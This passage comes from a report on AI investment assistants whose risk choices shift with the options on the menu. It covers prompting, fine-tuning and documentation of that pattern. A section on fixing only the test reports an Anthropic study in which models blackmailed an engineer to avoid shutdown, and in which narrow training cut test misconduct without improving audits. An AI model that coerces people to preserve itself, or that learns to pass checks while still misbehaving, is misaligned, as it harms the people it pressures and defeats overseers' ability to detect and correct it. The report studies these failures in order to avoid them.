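The client can also leave the menu alone and tell the assistant how much risk to take. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can do this. They analysed results from 267 US adults, who chose between 13 pairs of gambles, wrote instructions for an AI agent and then chose from 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict the new choices from different kinds of information:

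| Information given to Claude | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices were as useful as the person's instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy. Instructions written by Claude worked nearly as well as the choices, so the main problem was what people wrote. Their instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. People were also poor at judging which method suited them. Among those for whom one method worked better, only 56% picked it, not significantly better than chance.

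Written instructions worked worst for people whose choices resembled the Allais paradox. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such patterns per person, including reversed versions. Each pattern lowered Claude's accuracy by 4.1 points when it had the person's instructions, but by only 2.6 when it had their earlier choices. In Lim's risk model, anyone with an Allais pattern also has preferences that change with some menus. If the model describes these people correctly, the clients with most reason to want a context-sensitive assistant may find it hardest to describe what they want. They could instead show the assistant what they would choose when a guaranteed account is offered and when it isn't.

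All the gambles came in pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether stating a preference stops a third option from changing the choice. The evidence from smaller models is less encouraging. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave a questionnaire about financial risk to six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Telling the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 to be cautious lowered its risk-tolerance score from 25.6 to 14.7, and telling it to be aggressive raised it to 42.2. But including up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help the models match a specific utility function. Claude learned something useful from two examples, so their value probably depends on the model.

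### Fine-tuning a risk attitude

Fine-tuning continues a model's training, so the new preference doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the smaller Llama to follow their formula for scoring portfolios, in which a higher β means more risk aversion. For each pair of investments, they calculated the log-odds that a chooser with the target β would favour one over the other, then trained the model to produce those log-odds.

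The first target was a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and the trained model reached 0.000087. The second was 0.0045, and the model reached 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both lie outside. The misses hardly matter in practice. For an investment with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%, each miss changes the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point of return.

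They did retest for menu effects, using menus that were not in the training data. Their final method penalised the model for favouring a particular letter, and for changing its odds of choosing one investment over another when a third, worse than both, was added to the menu. An earlier method had neither penalty. The last column of the table shows the change in expected return that would produce the typical shift in odds, assuming that shift is the same on every menu.

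| Version of Llama 3.1 (8B) | Target β | IIA score | Implied change in odds | Equivalent change in return (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 4.2 |
| Without penalties | 0.0001 | 0.355 | 4.6 times | 2.1 |
| Without penalties | 0.0045 | 0.587 | 2.4 times | 1.3 |
| With penalties | 0.0001 | 0.948 | 1.1 times | 0.1 |
| With penalties | 0.0045 | 0.800 | 1.5 times | 0.6 |

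Training the risk attitude alone made the menu effect much worse as measured by the IIA score, and adding the penalties fully reversed this only for the risk-neutral target. But the original model scored well largely because it barely responded to returns. Relative to each version's response to returns, the third investment had less effect after every kind of training than before, and the least effect when training included the penalties.

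The training and the retest used the same kind of third option, an investment worse than the other two. A guaranteed account is not worse in every respect, so it might still change the trained model's choices. Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that training on short menus may not carry over fully to longer ones. They fine-tuned models to match choices generated from a target utility function with some randomness, so even a perfect copy could not match every choice. For one risk-averse target, the instruction-tuned Llama matched 92.2% of choices from pairs, about two points below the best possible score of 94.3%. On menus of four, it matched 77.8%, about eight points below the best possible 86.2%.

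### The risk of fixing only the test

Training on the menus that exposed a reversal may teach the model to pass that test and little else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with a different kind of behaviour. Anthropic had tested its models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well.

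Training on dilemmas like the test improved the test result but did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, so it made the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, improved the test result just as much and led to better results on an audit.

Menu training could fail in the same way, although the experiment didn't involve menus. Suppose a client prefers the riskier fund, and a developer trains the assistant to buy it whether or not the guaranteed account is on the menu. The assistant might learn that an option it rejects shouldn't affect its choice between the others. It might instead learn always to buy the riskier fund, or never to choose a guaranteed account. Any of these lessons would let it pass a test on the same menus. To tell them apart, the developer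 needs to test it with a client who prefers the steadier fund and another who wants the account.

What a model learns from fine-tuning can also depend on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first trained on documents describing different intended behaviour. Explaining in the training data why the account shouldn't matter might therefore help the assistant learn the intended lesson. The developer should still keep some menus out of training, including some with other kinds of added option and some from other tasks, such as choosing a supplier or a payment date.

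Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular trick that gets around a model's safeguards. A reversal that occurs with only one product in one task might be narrow enough. If safe options make the assistant more cautious in many tasks, training it on funds alone is less likely to be enough.

### When to keep the pattern

A client whose own preferences change with the menu in the same way has good reason to keep the pattern. Separate scoring, or fine-tuning towards a single utility function, would make the assistant more consistent but less faithful to that client. The assistant can keep the reversal if the client confirms that they want both choices and there are no other grounds for calling it an error.

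If a counterparty can add and withdraw options, the assistant also needs to follow the rule described earlier and refuse anything worse than what it has already given up.

The developer should document the pattern so that nobody later mistakes it for a fault or relies on it where it doesn't hold. A useful entry might read: "The assistant usually buys the steadier fund when a guaranteed account is available and the riskier fund when it isn't. The client has confirmed both choices." The entry should also give how often the assistant makes each choice, the menus and wordings tested, and the model version, because an update could change the pattern. The assistant's records need to include the full menu for each purchase. Otherwise, an auditor would see that the assistant bought different funds for the same client but couldn't tell why.
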